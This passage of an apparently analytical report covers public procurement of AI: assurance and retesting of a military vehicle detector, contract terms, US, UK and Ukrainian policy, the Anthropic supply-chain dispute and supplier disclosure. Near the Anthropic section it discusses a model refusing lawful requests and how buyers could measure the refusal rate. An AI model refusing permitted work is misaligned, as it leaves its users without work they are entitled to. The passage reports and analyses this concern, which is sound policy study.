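When the supplier retrains the software, the traffic counts in the army's assurance case are still valid, and so is the evidence that a lock keeps the software off unsuitable roads. But the error-free test on 60,000 civilian vehicles covers only the old version. The trial with planted wrong labels may no longer apply either, because analysts may find the new version's errors harder to spot. The army can tell that it has a different model because the digital fingerprint of the model file will have changed. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, the buyer has no file to check and may never learn of the change.

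The Pentagon wants to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If the army replaced its detector every 30 days and wanted to show that each version mislabels fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, it would have to repeat the 2,995 error-free trials every time, or about 100 a day. On a road with 300 civilian vehicles an hour, 100 would pass in 20 minutes. At €3 a vehicle, testing each version would cost about €9,000. For the stricter limit of 1 in 20,000, the army would need 2,000 trials a day, which would cost about €2.2 million a year.

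A test that took all 30 days would finish just as the next version arrived. To use each version for 25 days, the army would have to test it in the first five, which means about 600 vehicles a day for the looser limit and 12,000 for the stricter one. The army also can't film snow in summer, so it would have to use stored winter footage to test versions that arrive then.

Chance also causes problems when tests are this frequent. If the supplier sends 12 good updates a year, each mislabelling 2 civilian vehicles in 10,000, five or six will probably fail the 2,995-vehicle test. If it sends 12 updates that each mislabel exactly 1 in 1,000, the limit, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass.

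Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, writes that the US armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. At that pace, if a developer replaced its model every month, the approved model would be several versions out of date before any unit could use it. Courtney, a US Navy officer, proposes a 72-hour automated check for low-risk tools such as chatbots, but would still require a full assurance case for targeting software.

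### Freezing, retesting and rolling back

The simplest way to keep evidence valid is to freeze the version. This suits a detector that runs on the drone unit's own computer, but the army then gives up improvements and may be left with a known security flaw. The traffic can also change while the software stays the same. If farmers start buying a new kind of tractor, or the enemy repaints its trucks, the old test results stop applying. In a separate review of federal AI purchases, GAO lists this kind of decline among buyers' concerns.

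In change-impact analysis, engineers work out which claims a change could affect and test only those again. If the supplier changes the colour of the boxes on the screen, the army may need to repeat the trial with analysts but not the test on 60,000 vehicles. The method is much less useful after retraining, which can change the model's output for any vehicle, including those the engineers didn't intend to affect.

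Regression tests check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The army would keep a collection of difficult footage, including every civilian vehicle that an earlier version mislabelled, and run each new version on it. This takes hours and catches old errors that return, but not new kinds of error. The army must also withhold this footage from the supplier.

In shadow running, the new version labels vehicles in live footage alongside the old one, while analysts see only the old version's labels. The army needs to identify only the vehicles that the new version alone labels as military. The new version's error rate is at most the old version's rate plus the share of all civilian vehicles that only the new version wrongly labels as military.

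At 2 million civilian vehicles a year, the software judges about 120,000 in 22 days. If none of the update's additional labels in that time is wrong, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the update adds fewer than 1 error per 40,000 vehicles. If the army had already shown with the same confidence that the old version's rate was below 1 in 40,000, the new version meets the limit of 1 in 20,000. The combined confidence may be as low as 90%, because each of the two results has a 5% chance of being wrong. The result applies only to the season in which the army ran the comparison, and each further update could add another 1 error per 40,000 vehicles.

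Rollback means returning to the last approved version. Suppose an update gets through with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which produces five or six wrong labels a day. If the army notices and rolls back after two days, the update will have produced about 11 wrong labels, compared with about 164 after 30 days. Rollback is an inexpensive way to limit these errors, provided that the old version still works with the unit's other software and somebody is watching for errors.

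The army could combine these methods. Each spring it would run a full test on 120,000 civilian vehicles, for €360,000, and freeze that version. In autumn it would accept one update after regression tests and 22 days of shadow running. It could install urgent security fixes sooner, with a rollback ready. This would cost much less than a full test every month, but the unit would sometimes work with a model that is six months old.

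### Terms that keep assurance alive

The army can do little of this without rights in the contract, and each right has a price.

| Term | Possible wording in the drone purchase | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access for independent testing | The army and a laboratory of its choice may test every version | Laboratory fees, and a higher price from suppliers who fear leaks |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its settings, except urgent security repairs | Improvements arrive later |
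| Incident reporting | Each side reports a dangerous wrong label within 72 hours, even if an analyst caught it | Staff time and false alarms |
| Logs | The system records every label, its confidence score, the version and the analyst's decision | Storage, and a new store of secrets to protect |
| Duty to maintain the assurance case | The supplier revises its part before each update and after each serious incident | Engineers' and reviewers' time |
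| Remedies | The army may suspend use, roll back and withhold payment until the supplier repairs a fault | A higher price, because the supplier bears more risk |
| Exit | The army may use the last approved version for 18 months and keeps all test results and labelled footage | A licence fee |

Courtney notes that commercial licences can restrict software to particular users, programmes or environments, so an outside laboratory might breach a licence just by testing the software. Logs are also a risk because, according to a legal note on Mondaq, they may contain sensitive customer data even when the supplier doesn't use them for training. The army could keep the full logs and give the supplier only the clips in which the software made a mistake.

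A supplier that loses money for every incident it reports will report fewer incidents. The army should therefore deduct money for late or missing reports rather than for incidents, which it should investigate. It can also tie payment to delivery of the assurance case. DoD recommends making important reports separate payment milestones and withholding an appropriate amount if one is missing. Separate milestones matter most in fixed-price agreements with fixed milestones, where DoD sees little or no need for other performance reports.

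Under an "other transaction", buyers also have to write their own rules for disputes, because the law that governs disputes over standard US contracts doesn't apply. DoD suggests remedies such as repaying the government's investment or handing over technical data and software. It adds that a buyer may need the right to secure a critical requirement by changing the agreement without the supplier's consent. The agreement should then set out how the two sides will work out any compensation.

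### When few developers supply the models

A large AI developer may refuse these terms because an army is a small customer compared with its commercial business. The problem is worse when the army buys through another company. If Bid B's supplier built its detector on a commercial model, the supplier can promise notice of changes to that model only if the developer agrees to notify it. The army should ask bidders to show that their agreements with developers contain the same duties.

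The army has the most bargaining power before it signs, while several bidders still want the contract. Afterwards, the supplier can refuse to add a term, or charge up to what it would cost the army to switch to another product. If new tests, integration and training for that product would cost €900,000, the supplier can charge almost that much for access to its logs.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, addresses this risk. It tells agencies to watch data portability to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor", as Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* reports. Labelled footage is the most valuable thing for the drone unit to own, because the unit can use it to test a rival vendor's detector.

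Smaller buyers can negotiate together or through a central purchasing body, and a proposed federal contract rule would give US agencies some common terms. If a developer still refuses, the army can make up for some of the missing rights by keeping its own logs, running its regression tests every week to detect unannounced changes, and restricting the software to tasks where a wrong answer does little harm. However, it cannot replace the developer's knowledge of incidents at other customers.

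Strict contract terms may also drive away good suppliers. DoD uses "other transactions" partly to attract companies that avoid government work because of its special conditions. Courtney proposes a standard clause giving all US services the right to use and modify a purchased model, but accepts that it would narrow the pool of vendors. The army should therefore insist only on the terms it needs to keep a safety claim current, such as notice of changes and access for testing, and negotiate the rest.

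### Duties that US guidance leaves open

Even a buyer with enough bargaining power has to know what to ask for. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether buyers can learn this from the official guidance for the software acquisition pathway, DoD's main route for buying software. They compared two hypothetical programmes, one for an AI system that combines images, radar and intelligence reports to recommend targets to a human operator, and one for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

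They checked what the guidance requires for each of five planning problems in both programmes. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, such as a named role or a trigger for a decision; "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently; and "absent" if it offered nothing meaningful.

| Planning problem for the targeting system | Rating | What Lugo and Davis found lacking |
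|---|---|---|
| Data and rights to it | Partial | Minimum standards for recording where training data came from, how good the labels are and which version is in use |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | AI-specific criteria in the core guidance, since they appear only in supplements |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record that links each release to its data, model weights and settings |
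| Management after delivery | Partial | Triggers for retraining and renewed approval, and a standard for detecting decline |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review that checks whether people can really override the system |

The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting system, OMB's memorandum supports independent evaluation, rollback and performance standards that new versions must meet before deployment. But Lugo and Davis found no clear rule for when worsening results should lead to retraining or a new approval, so a team may handle a new model as an ordinary software update. Without a record of what went into each release, the team may also be unable to explain a failure or roll back with confidence.

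One analyst assigned all the ratings, and the study covers planning documents, not signed contracts. It therefore shows where a programme could overlook a duty, but not how often programmes do. A Pentagon test manual that Courtney cites, but that Lugo and Davis don't list among the principal documents, requires managers to have processes for detecting and responding to changes in performance. So managers have a duty to watch for decline, but a programme still has to decide how much decline calls for action.

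Courtney describes two further gaps. Each US service decides for itself how much evidence an assurance case needs, so a second service may have to start again with the same model. The Pentagon's monthly AI reports concentrate on new capabilities rather than fielded ones whose performance is slipping. He proposes automatic monitoring, yearly updates of assurance cases and an "AI bill of materials" that accompanies each model and lists its data, components, security tests and usage rights. Yearly updates would be too slow for a model that changes every month, so the contract should also require an update whenever the model changes.

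The army can write the missing trigger itself. Software with an error rate at the limit of 1 in 20,000 would produce about eight wrong labels a month, and analysts would catch nearly all of them. If the army investigates whenever analysts reject 15 or more labels in a month, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the error rate doubles, it will investigate in nearly two months out of three.

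### Warning signs after award

A supplier's monthly report may show more units, more hours and more vehicles judged, but no count of wrong labels. The army then knows that exposure is growing, but not how much harm the software is doing. The army should also be suspicious of a count that is always zero. Software that mislabels only 1 civilian vehicle in 100,000 would make about 20 errors a year, and the chance of it making none in six months is about 1 in 22,000. If the count stays at zero, either the software is far more accurate than that, or people are missing the errors or not reporting them. The army can test whether errors are caught and reported by planting some wrong labels and checking whether they appear in the report.

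The same check helps when analysts reject fewer and fewer labels. The software may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped looking closely after months without a serious mistake.

Waived tests are another sign. An officer may have a good reason to skip a test during an emergency, but officers who keep renewing the waiver have dropped the requirement without deciding to. Each waiver should record who granted it, why, when it ends and what restrictions on use apply until then.

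An assurance case that never changes is probably out of date. After a year with two updates, a new region and dozens of rejected labels, the case should contain new evidence and new defeaters. Reviewers can begin by comparing the fingerprint of the model in the case with that of the model on the unit's computer. If the two differ, the unit should return to the approved version until somebody has tested the new one.

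## What defence buyers measure and require

Real procurement officers have less freedom to choose their criteria than the army in the invented purchase, because ministers and legislatures tell them what to reward, what to require and which steps they may skip. American buyers now have orders to measure speed. British buyers have a directive on dependable AI and separate rules on speed, and Ukraine lets military units make their own purchases.

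### The American strategy as a set of measures

The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January. The strategy launches seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including software agents for battle management and a platform that gives three million staff access to commercial models. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) tracks the projects' progress. Several of Hegseth's orders change what the department buys or keeps.

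| Order | Effect on purchases | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Measure deployment speed and operational cycle time for the seven projects | Monthly reports to the deputy secretary focus on these figures | None stated |
| Deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release | A "primary procurement criterion" for future models | None stated |
| Create benchmarks for "model objectivity" | Another primary criterion | 9 April 2026 |
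| Put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services | In effect a gate, since a supplier that refuses cannot sign | 8 July 2026 |
| Measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions | These figures mainly decide which systems keep their funding | None stated |
| Set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" | The board may waive requirements that do not come from statute | None stated |

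Hegseth sees military AI as a race and argues that commercial models improve so quickly that the armed forces cannot work with versions that are months or years old. He wants small teams to compete, give operators their systems and collect feedback within days. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By alignment he presumably means how far a model behaves as people intend. Quick updates can also make a system safer, because they fix known faults sooner.

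Goussac and Boulanin point out that the slow steps in procurement also serve as oversight, so a state that removes them to buy faster may lose safeguards. They don't think states have to choose between speed and responsibility, but they found that the Pentagon's public documents don't resolve the tension between fast buying and thorough legal, safety and ethical review.

How much the 30-day criterion reduces testing depends on its weight, which the memorandum does not specify. Suppose a buyer allots 40 of 100 points to speed and 10 to safety, and deducts one speed point for each day after the thirtieth. Ten more days of testing would then lower a bid's score by 10 points. To make up the loss, the tests would have to raise the bid's safety score from zero to the full 10 points.

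A buyer can avoid part of this conflict by testing models before their release, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. If a developer hands over a model six weeks before release, evaluators have 72 days instead of 30, but they must check that the released version is the one they tested. The criterion also lets developers hold a model back for safety reasons, because the 30 days start only when the model becomes public.

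Hegseth uses "model objectivity" to mean freedom from ideological "tuning" that stops a model from answering truthfully. Truthful answers matter to an officer who uses a language model to summarise intelligence, but the criterion is irrelevant to a vehicle detector, which answers no questions. Ren and colleagues found that scores on truthfulness tests largely rise with general capability, so such a test may mostly favour models the department would have chosen anyway. Civilian agencies face a similar problem with the "unbiased AI" contract templates of October 2026.

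Usage is easy to count, but a higher count can reflect more errors. In the earlier comparison of two detectors, System 1 labelled 665 vehicles as military and System 2 labelled 459. If an analyst spends a minute on each label, System 1 shows 45% more use, and most of the difference comes from wrong labels. A mission-impact metric could correct for this if it counted wrong labels, but it would make the distortion worse if it counted only the targets that analysts forwarded. The choice matters a great deal when a system's continued funding depends on the metric.

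The waiver board makes the source of each safeguard important. The department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires rigorous verification, realistic tests and approval by several senior officials. Because the directive is policy rather than statute, the board can apparently waive at least the parts that do not restate a law. A limit on mislabelled civilian vehicles would be just as open to waiver if it appeared only in a programme's own documents.

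Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. Under the department's 2022 responsible-AI plan, officials were to draft standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies when a system could not meet the department's ethical principles. The standard language Hegseth ordered in 2026 concerns the buyer's freedom to use the product.

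### What the department has done so far

Under the memorandum, progress reports go to senior officials, and nobody is required to publish them, so outsiders learn most about the orders that affect suppliers. The department began pursuing its terms of use before January and has done so vigorously. OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Anthropic did not, and the department began removing its model, Claude.

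That removal gives a rough idea of how fast the department can change models. Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic on 27 February, and the department gave itself until 30 September, about seven months, to end all work with the company. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that a fast-tracked migration was nearly complete and that the first military-tuned frontier models were in use. Changing supplier is harder than installing an existing supplier's update, so the department could still meet the 30-day target for updates. But Courtney's figure of three to six months or longer for authorising software suggests that meeting the target would require a large change in practice.

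The Defense Innovation Unit asked industry for an evaluation harness in March. None of these steps shows whether faster deployment has made units more effective or their systems more prone to dangerous errors. A deployment-speed metric cannot measure either, however accurately the CDAO records it.

### Fewer independent testers, new duties in law

The department had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic trials of major weapons and report on them to the secretary and to Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader). He expected to save more than $300 million a year and said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require.

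The armed services have their own test organisations, so trials did not stop. If the office was mainly repeating their work, the department has lost little. But the office was valuable partly because it was independent of the people who want a system fielded. An army test centre that reports a problem with the drone software may delay a programme its superiors support, and an office of 46 people can question fewer such reports than one of 94. The savings show up in the next budget, but a fault the office would have caught may take years to appear and may never be traced to the cut.

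Congress has added duties that the waiver board cannot remove. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as tampering with models. It also requires a framework of security standards for AI suppliers, and the department must write that framework into its procurement rules. A separate provision creates a team to assess AI models. The team must produce a common assessment framework by June 2027 and assess major systems by January 2028.

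Security standards of this kind protect a model from theft and sabotage, but they do little to stop a detector that nobody has attacked from mistaking a tractor for a tank. The assessment framework could cover such errors, but it will arrive about 17 months after Hegseth told the department to speed up, and many contracts will be signed before then.

The 2027 act was still a bill in early November 2026. The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, as Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports. In the Senate, a motion to limit debate on taking up the Senate version had failed 50 to 46, and one analyst expected the final act to slip to early 2027. Both versions contain provisions on AI and on acquisition, but neither binds buyers until the two chambers agree on a text and it becomes law. An authorisation act sets policy but doesn't supply money, so testers would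 still depend on a separate spending bill.

### Anthropic's two limits

The "any lawful use" order led to a sharp dispute over what a supplier of military AI may refuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic passed 18 months of security vetting and in July 2025 won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

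In autumn 2025, the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, and told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

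Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because he considered Claude too unreliable for it and a mistake could be grave. He supported the limit on surveillance because he thought AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department switch suppliers if it thought Anthropic was the wrong one.

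The Pentagon considered the limits unnecessary because law and military policy already covered both subjects. It also objected to a company having any say over operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto. He gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

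Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed in March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

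Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He was speaking in a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that a model is a supply chain risk if the companies that build weapons cannot use it for their work. His description does not match the district court's account, in which only the limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were still in dispute by the end of the talks.

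### Two courts, two definitions

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic, which violated the company's right to free speech. The department could choose its suppliers, but it could not punish one for its opinions. Lin thought the government's behaviour contradicted its claim to fear sabotage. It had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and it kept negotiating after it announced the ban. During those later talks, Michael's department wrote that the two sides were "very close". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect.

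A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The results were opposite partly because the two laws are worded differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute on military procurement, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
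| Who has to pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Exclusion from the department's contracts upheld |

The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and gave him the benefit of the doubt because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two pieces of evidence: researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms did not allow a possible military operation. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable even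 though Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

Both pieces of evidence are open to question. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The district court noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In an assurance case, a reviewer would ask the department to show that results from the commercial model carry over to Claude Gov. As for the operation, Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic never objected to any particular operation.

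The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. This reasoning would apply to almost any supplier of a language model. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

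Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former security officials, including the former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

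The case was still open in late November. The injunction still blocked the designation under the military procurement statute, but the exclusion under the 2018 act remained in force. Contractors had to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer told them to in writing. Michael was asked on 20 November whether the department still used Claude, and he said it did not use it for "war activities" or in its supply chain.

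### Whether a supplier's limit is safety or lost capability

Anthropic's limits on Claude were only contract terms, so they did not reduce the model's capability. But a contract does reduce military capability if it forbids a task for which a force planned to use the model. The size of the loss depends on how often the task comes up and what else the force can use.

Suppose a restricted model gives an army an effectiveness of 0.74 on every mission for which it may use the model, and people working alone achieve 0.50 on the others. An unrestricted rival gives 0.70 on all missions. If a share x of missions is off limits, the restricted model's average is

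0.74·(1 − x) + 0.50·x = 0.74 − 0.24·x,

which stays above 0.70 until x reaches about 17%. A known limit on a few missions is then a modest cost, and the army can plan around it.

The result changes if the army discovers the limit in the middle of an operation. If each such surprise does as much harm as a complete success does good, it counts as −1 instead of 0.50, and the restricted model scores lower than its rival once surprises affect more than about 2.3% of missions. The government's best argument is about surprises of this kind. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, argued that a vendor's power to withhold or alter access creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

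But a clause that permits every lawful use does not by itself prevent surprise refusals, which come from a model's training or from a supplier that cuts off service. The buyer can measure how often a model refuses lawful requests by running its own tasks on the exact version it will receive. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent requests without a refusal would show that the refusal rate is below 1 in 1,000 for requests of that kind. The contract can also guarantee continued access to the last approved version, as in the drone purchase.

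These calculations still leave out harm to other people, which was the reason for the limits. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons resembles a statement of operating conditions, a part of safety assurance in which a supplier says which uses its evidence supports. The department could have tested his claim, and might have found Claude fit for some autonomous tasks and unfit for others.

The limit on surveillance is less clearly about reliability, since a model that tracked millions of Americans without error would trouble Anthropic more than one that made mistakes. The limit would protect people outside the contract from a harm the buyer might not count, but many people would rather have elected officials and courts set such limits than a company. Voters cannot remove a supplier, and another supplier might impose limits that protect nobody.

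The department's position also has a problem. If law and policy already rule out the uses that the limits forbid, the limits barely restrict its operations, and the dispute was about who decides. Otherwise, the limits prohibited some uses that law and policy allow. In either case, a contract for "any lawful use" is no evidence that a model is good enough for every lawful use. The buyer has to find out where the model fails, and the Pentagon took on that job after halving its operational test office.

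### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The British Ministry of Defence (MOD) adopted five principles for AI in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In November 2024 it issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that directs defence teams to put the principles into practice. Goussac and Boulanin note that the directive applies to all defence projects that include AI. Each of the ministry's main commands and organisations has since appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, whose job includes making sure that the command or organisation has the processes to apply the principles.

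JSP 936 is an internal policy, so it generally affects a supplier through the terms a project team writes into the tender and contract. If the army in the drone purchase were British, its team would struggle to show that the software was reliable without the supplier's test results, or that the team had reduced bias and harm without knowing which civilian vehicles were missing from the training footage. A careful team would demand the test results and the details of the footage before signing, because otherwise it would still have to comply with the directive but would depend on the supplier's goodwill to get them.

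Britain sets its rules on speed in a separate policy, the Integrated Procurement Model, also from 2024. It allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. It also makes "spiral development" the default, which means fielding a minimum version early and improving it with experience. The time limits cover a whole programme, so they are not comparable with the American target of 30 days for a new AI model.

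Like the staged fielding in the drone purchase, this can produce evidence for later steps. But somebody has to decide that the minimum version is safe enough, and Goussac and Boulanin found that the procurement model does not spell out how the MOD's commitment to responsible AI affects such decisions. The model does provide for expert challenge at the start of a programme, and the general safety test in JSP 376 also applies.

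All of this depends on people who can judge the evidence, and they are scarce. Goussac and Boulanin list a shortage of skilled workers among the problems that armed forces meet when they buy AI, along with hype that hides what products can do. Palantir and Anduril, two suppliers, told a House of Commons Defence Committee inquiry into the AI capacity and expertise of British defence that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. A team without a machine-learning expert cannot examine a supplier's evidence at that pace and can only collect and file the documents, which is roughly what happened with the Nimrod safety case.

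The AI Model Arena may ease the shortage, since one expert team can test many suppliers' models on the same platform. That team's choice of criteria would also have more influence.

### Buying in wartime Ukraine

Ukraine buys under far greater pressure. It needed cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery. Russian jamming cuts the links that remotely piloted drones depend on, so Ukrainian forces use drones that can carry out part of an attack without a pilot. Such an advantage can disappear within months as the other side adapts, according to Goussac and Boulanin, so a purchase that takes three years may deliver something obsolete.

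In April 2023, Ukraine's government set up Brave1 to connect the military with technology companies and investors. Units can now buy directly from its online marketplace, which lists more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, ground robots and surveillance systems. Suppliers therefore face the consequences of faults sooner. A unit whose drones keep losing their targets can tell the supplier the same week and buy from a competitor next time.

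Soldiers are good judges of frequent failures that hurt them, but they are badly placed to notice rare errors that hurt others. If a unit's software judges 500 civilian vehicles a month and mislabels 1 in 1,000, the unit has a 61% chance of seeing no errors that month. Units choosing their own software would probably rate it as faultless. If fifty such units pooled their records, they would expect to find 25 errors a month. Decentralised buying is therefore safer if somebody collects incident reports centrally.

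Technologies that Brave1 funds or markets reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review covering Ukrainian law, international humanitarian law and NATO-compatible standards. Little is public about how the review works. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulating AI in defence, because innovation has to be fast. Ukraine is making its choices under invasion, so they are weak grounds for a country at peace to drop the same checks.

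### Policies compared, and evidence of their effects

In the comparison below, "scored" means that a measure affects who wins or keeps funding, "gated" means that a product must pass it, and "documented" means that a policy calls for something without setting how much it counts in a purchase.

| Property | United States | United Kingdom | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Scored, with new models due within 30 days of release | Documented, with a three-year maximum for digital programmes | Built into direct buying by units |
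| Performance | Scored after purchase through usage and mission impact | Scored in the AI Model Arena | Judged by each unit when it buys |
| Security | Due to become a contract requirement under the 2026 act | Scored in the Arena | Unclear |
| Legal and ethical review | Gated for autonomous weapons, subject to possible waivers | Documented in JSP 936 | Reportedly gated, with few public details |
| Freedom from suppliers' usage limits | Gated through "any lawful use" terms | Absent from the Integrated Procurement Model | Unclear |
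| Harm to bystanders | Absent from the January metrics, though the laws of war apply | Gated by JSP 376, absent as a separate Arena criterion | Covered as far as the legal review reaches |

The table compares rules, and practice may be stricter or looser than the rules. An American programme office can insist on strict tests that no memorandum requires, and a British team can complete every form but learn little about the system it is buying. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states that speed up procurement carry out their commitments to responsible AI. They add that there is too little precise information to judge how much AI has changed the outcome of recent wars.

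Hegseth has no published comparison showing that units with month-old models do better than units with year-old ones, and his critics have no count of accidents that slower buying would have prevented. The Pentagon could start to fill these gaps by keeping records close to what its monthly reports already contain. For each fielded system, it would need to record the number of days between release and use, the tests that officials waived, and the dangerous errors per 10,000 decisions before and after each update.

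## What civilian public buyers measure and require

Civilian agencies buy AI to answer residents' questions, draft medical notes and screen applications for benefits. A mistake mostly harms the buyer's own citizens, who can complain, appeal and vote, unlike the people in the drone footage. But the measurement problem is similar. Suppose a city wants software that recommends which housing-benefit claims to reject. The city can easily count how many claims its staff process in a day, but someone has to re-examine rejected claims to find out how many eligible families the software turns away.

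### What suppliers disclose when cities ask

Many American cities begin by asking the supplier to fill in a form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, wrote an AI FactSheet with 23 open questions about a product's purpose, training data, testing and oversight. More than 300 public bodies use it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

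Two researchers scored the answers independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, which gives 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial disclosure and 3 for substantive disclosure. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for and the limits on its use, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. Twenty-two scored 1 on training data, and some of these wrote only that they had used proprietary methods or "tens of thousands of images".

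Twenty-one of the 39 FactSheets contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. Other suppliers gave a number without describing the test, for example "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No supplier reported a result on a public dataset, so a city could not repeat any of the tests. One supplier claimed that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. Such figures rarely came with a test that would reveal harm or limitations.

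A low score means only that a buyer cannot tell from the form how well a product works. The sample is also small. Even if the 39 had been drawn at random, the true share of suppliers without results could be anywhere between about 38% and 69%. These suppliers had chosen to join a coalition that promotes disclosure, so others may disclose less. But most knew that rivals could read their answers, and some would probably tell a buyer more in private.

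Suppliers gave Kuehnert and colleagues several reasons for withholding information. They feared that competitors would copy their methods and that public-records laws would expose whatever they sent to an agency. Many build on another company's model, and that company doesn't tell them what data it used. Some treated the FactSheet as an advertisement because the coalition publishes completed ones in a searchable register.

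A simple model shows how much the cost of disclosure matters. Suppose products' true test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing a score costs a supplier the equivalent of c points in lost secrets. Buyers assume that a silent supplier has the average score of all silent suppliers. If everyone below some score t stays silent, that average is t/2. The supplier at t gains equally from publishing and from silence, so

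t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

In the model, every supplier discloses its test results if doing so has no downside. If the downside is equivalent to losing 27 points, 54% withhold their results, which is the share in the study. If the city accepts results in confidence and the downside falls to 10 points, only 20% withhold them. The model assumes that every supplier has run a test and that buyers are suspicious of those that withhold results. If evaluators instead give every supplier that withholds results a middling 50, only suppliers with scores above 77 disclose them when the downside is 27 points. A city that wants test results should therefore announce that a missing result earns no points.

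### Scoring documents instead of products

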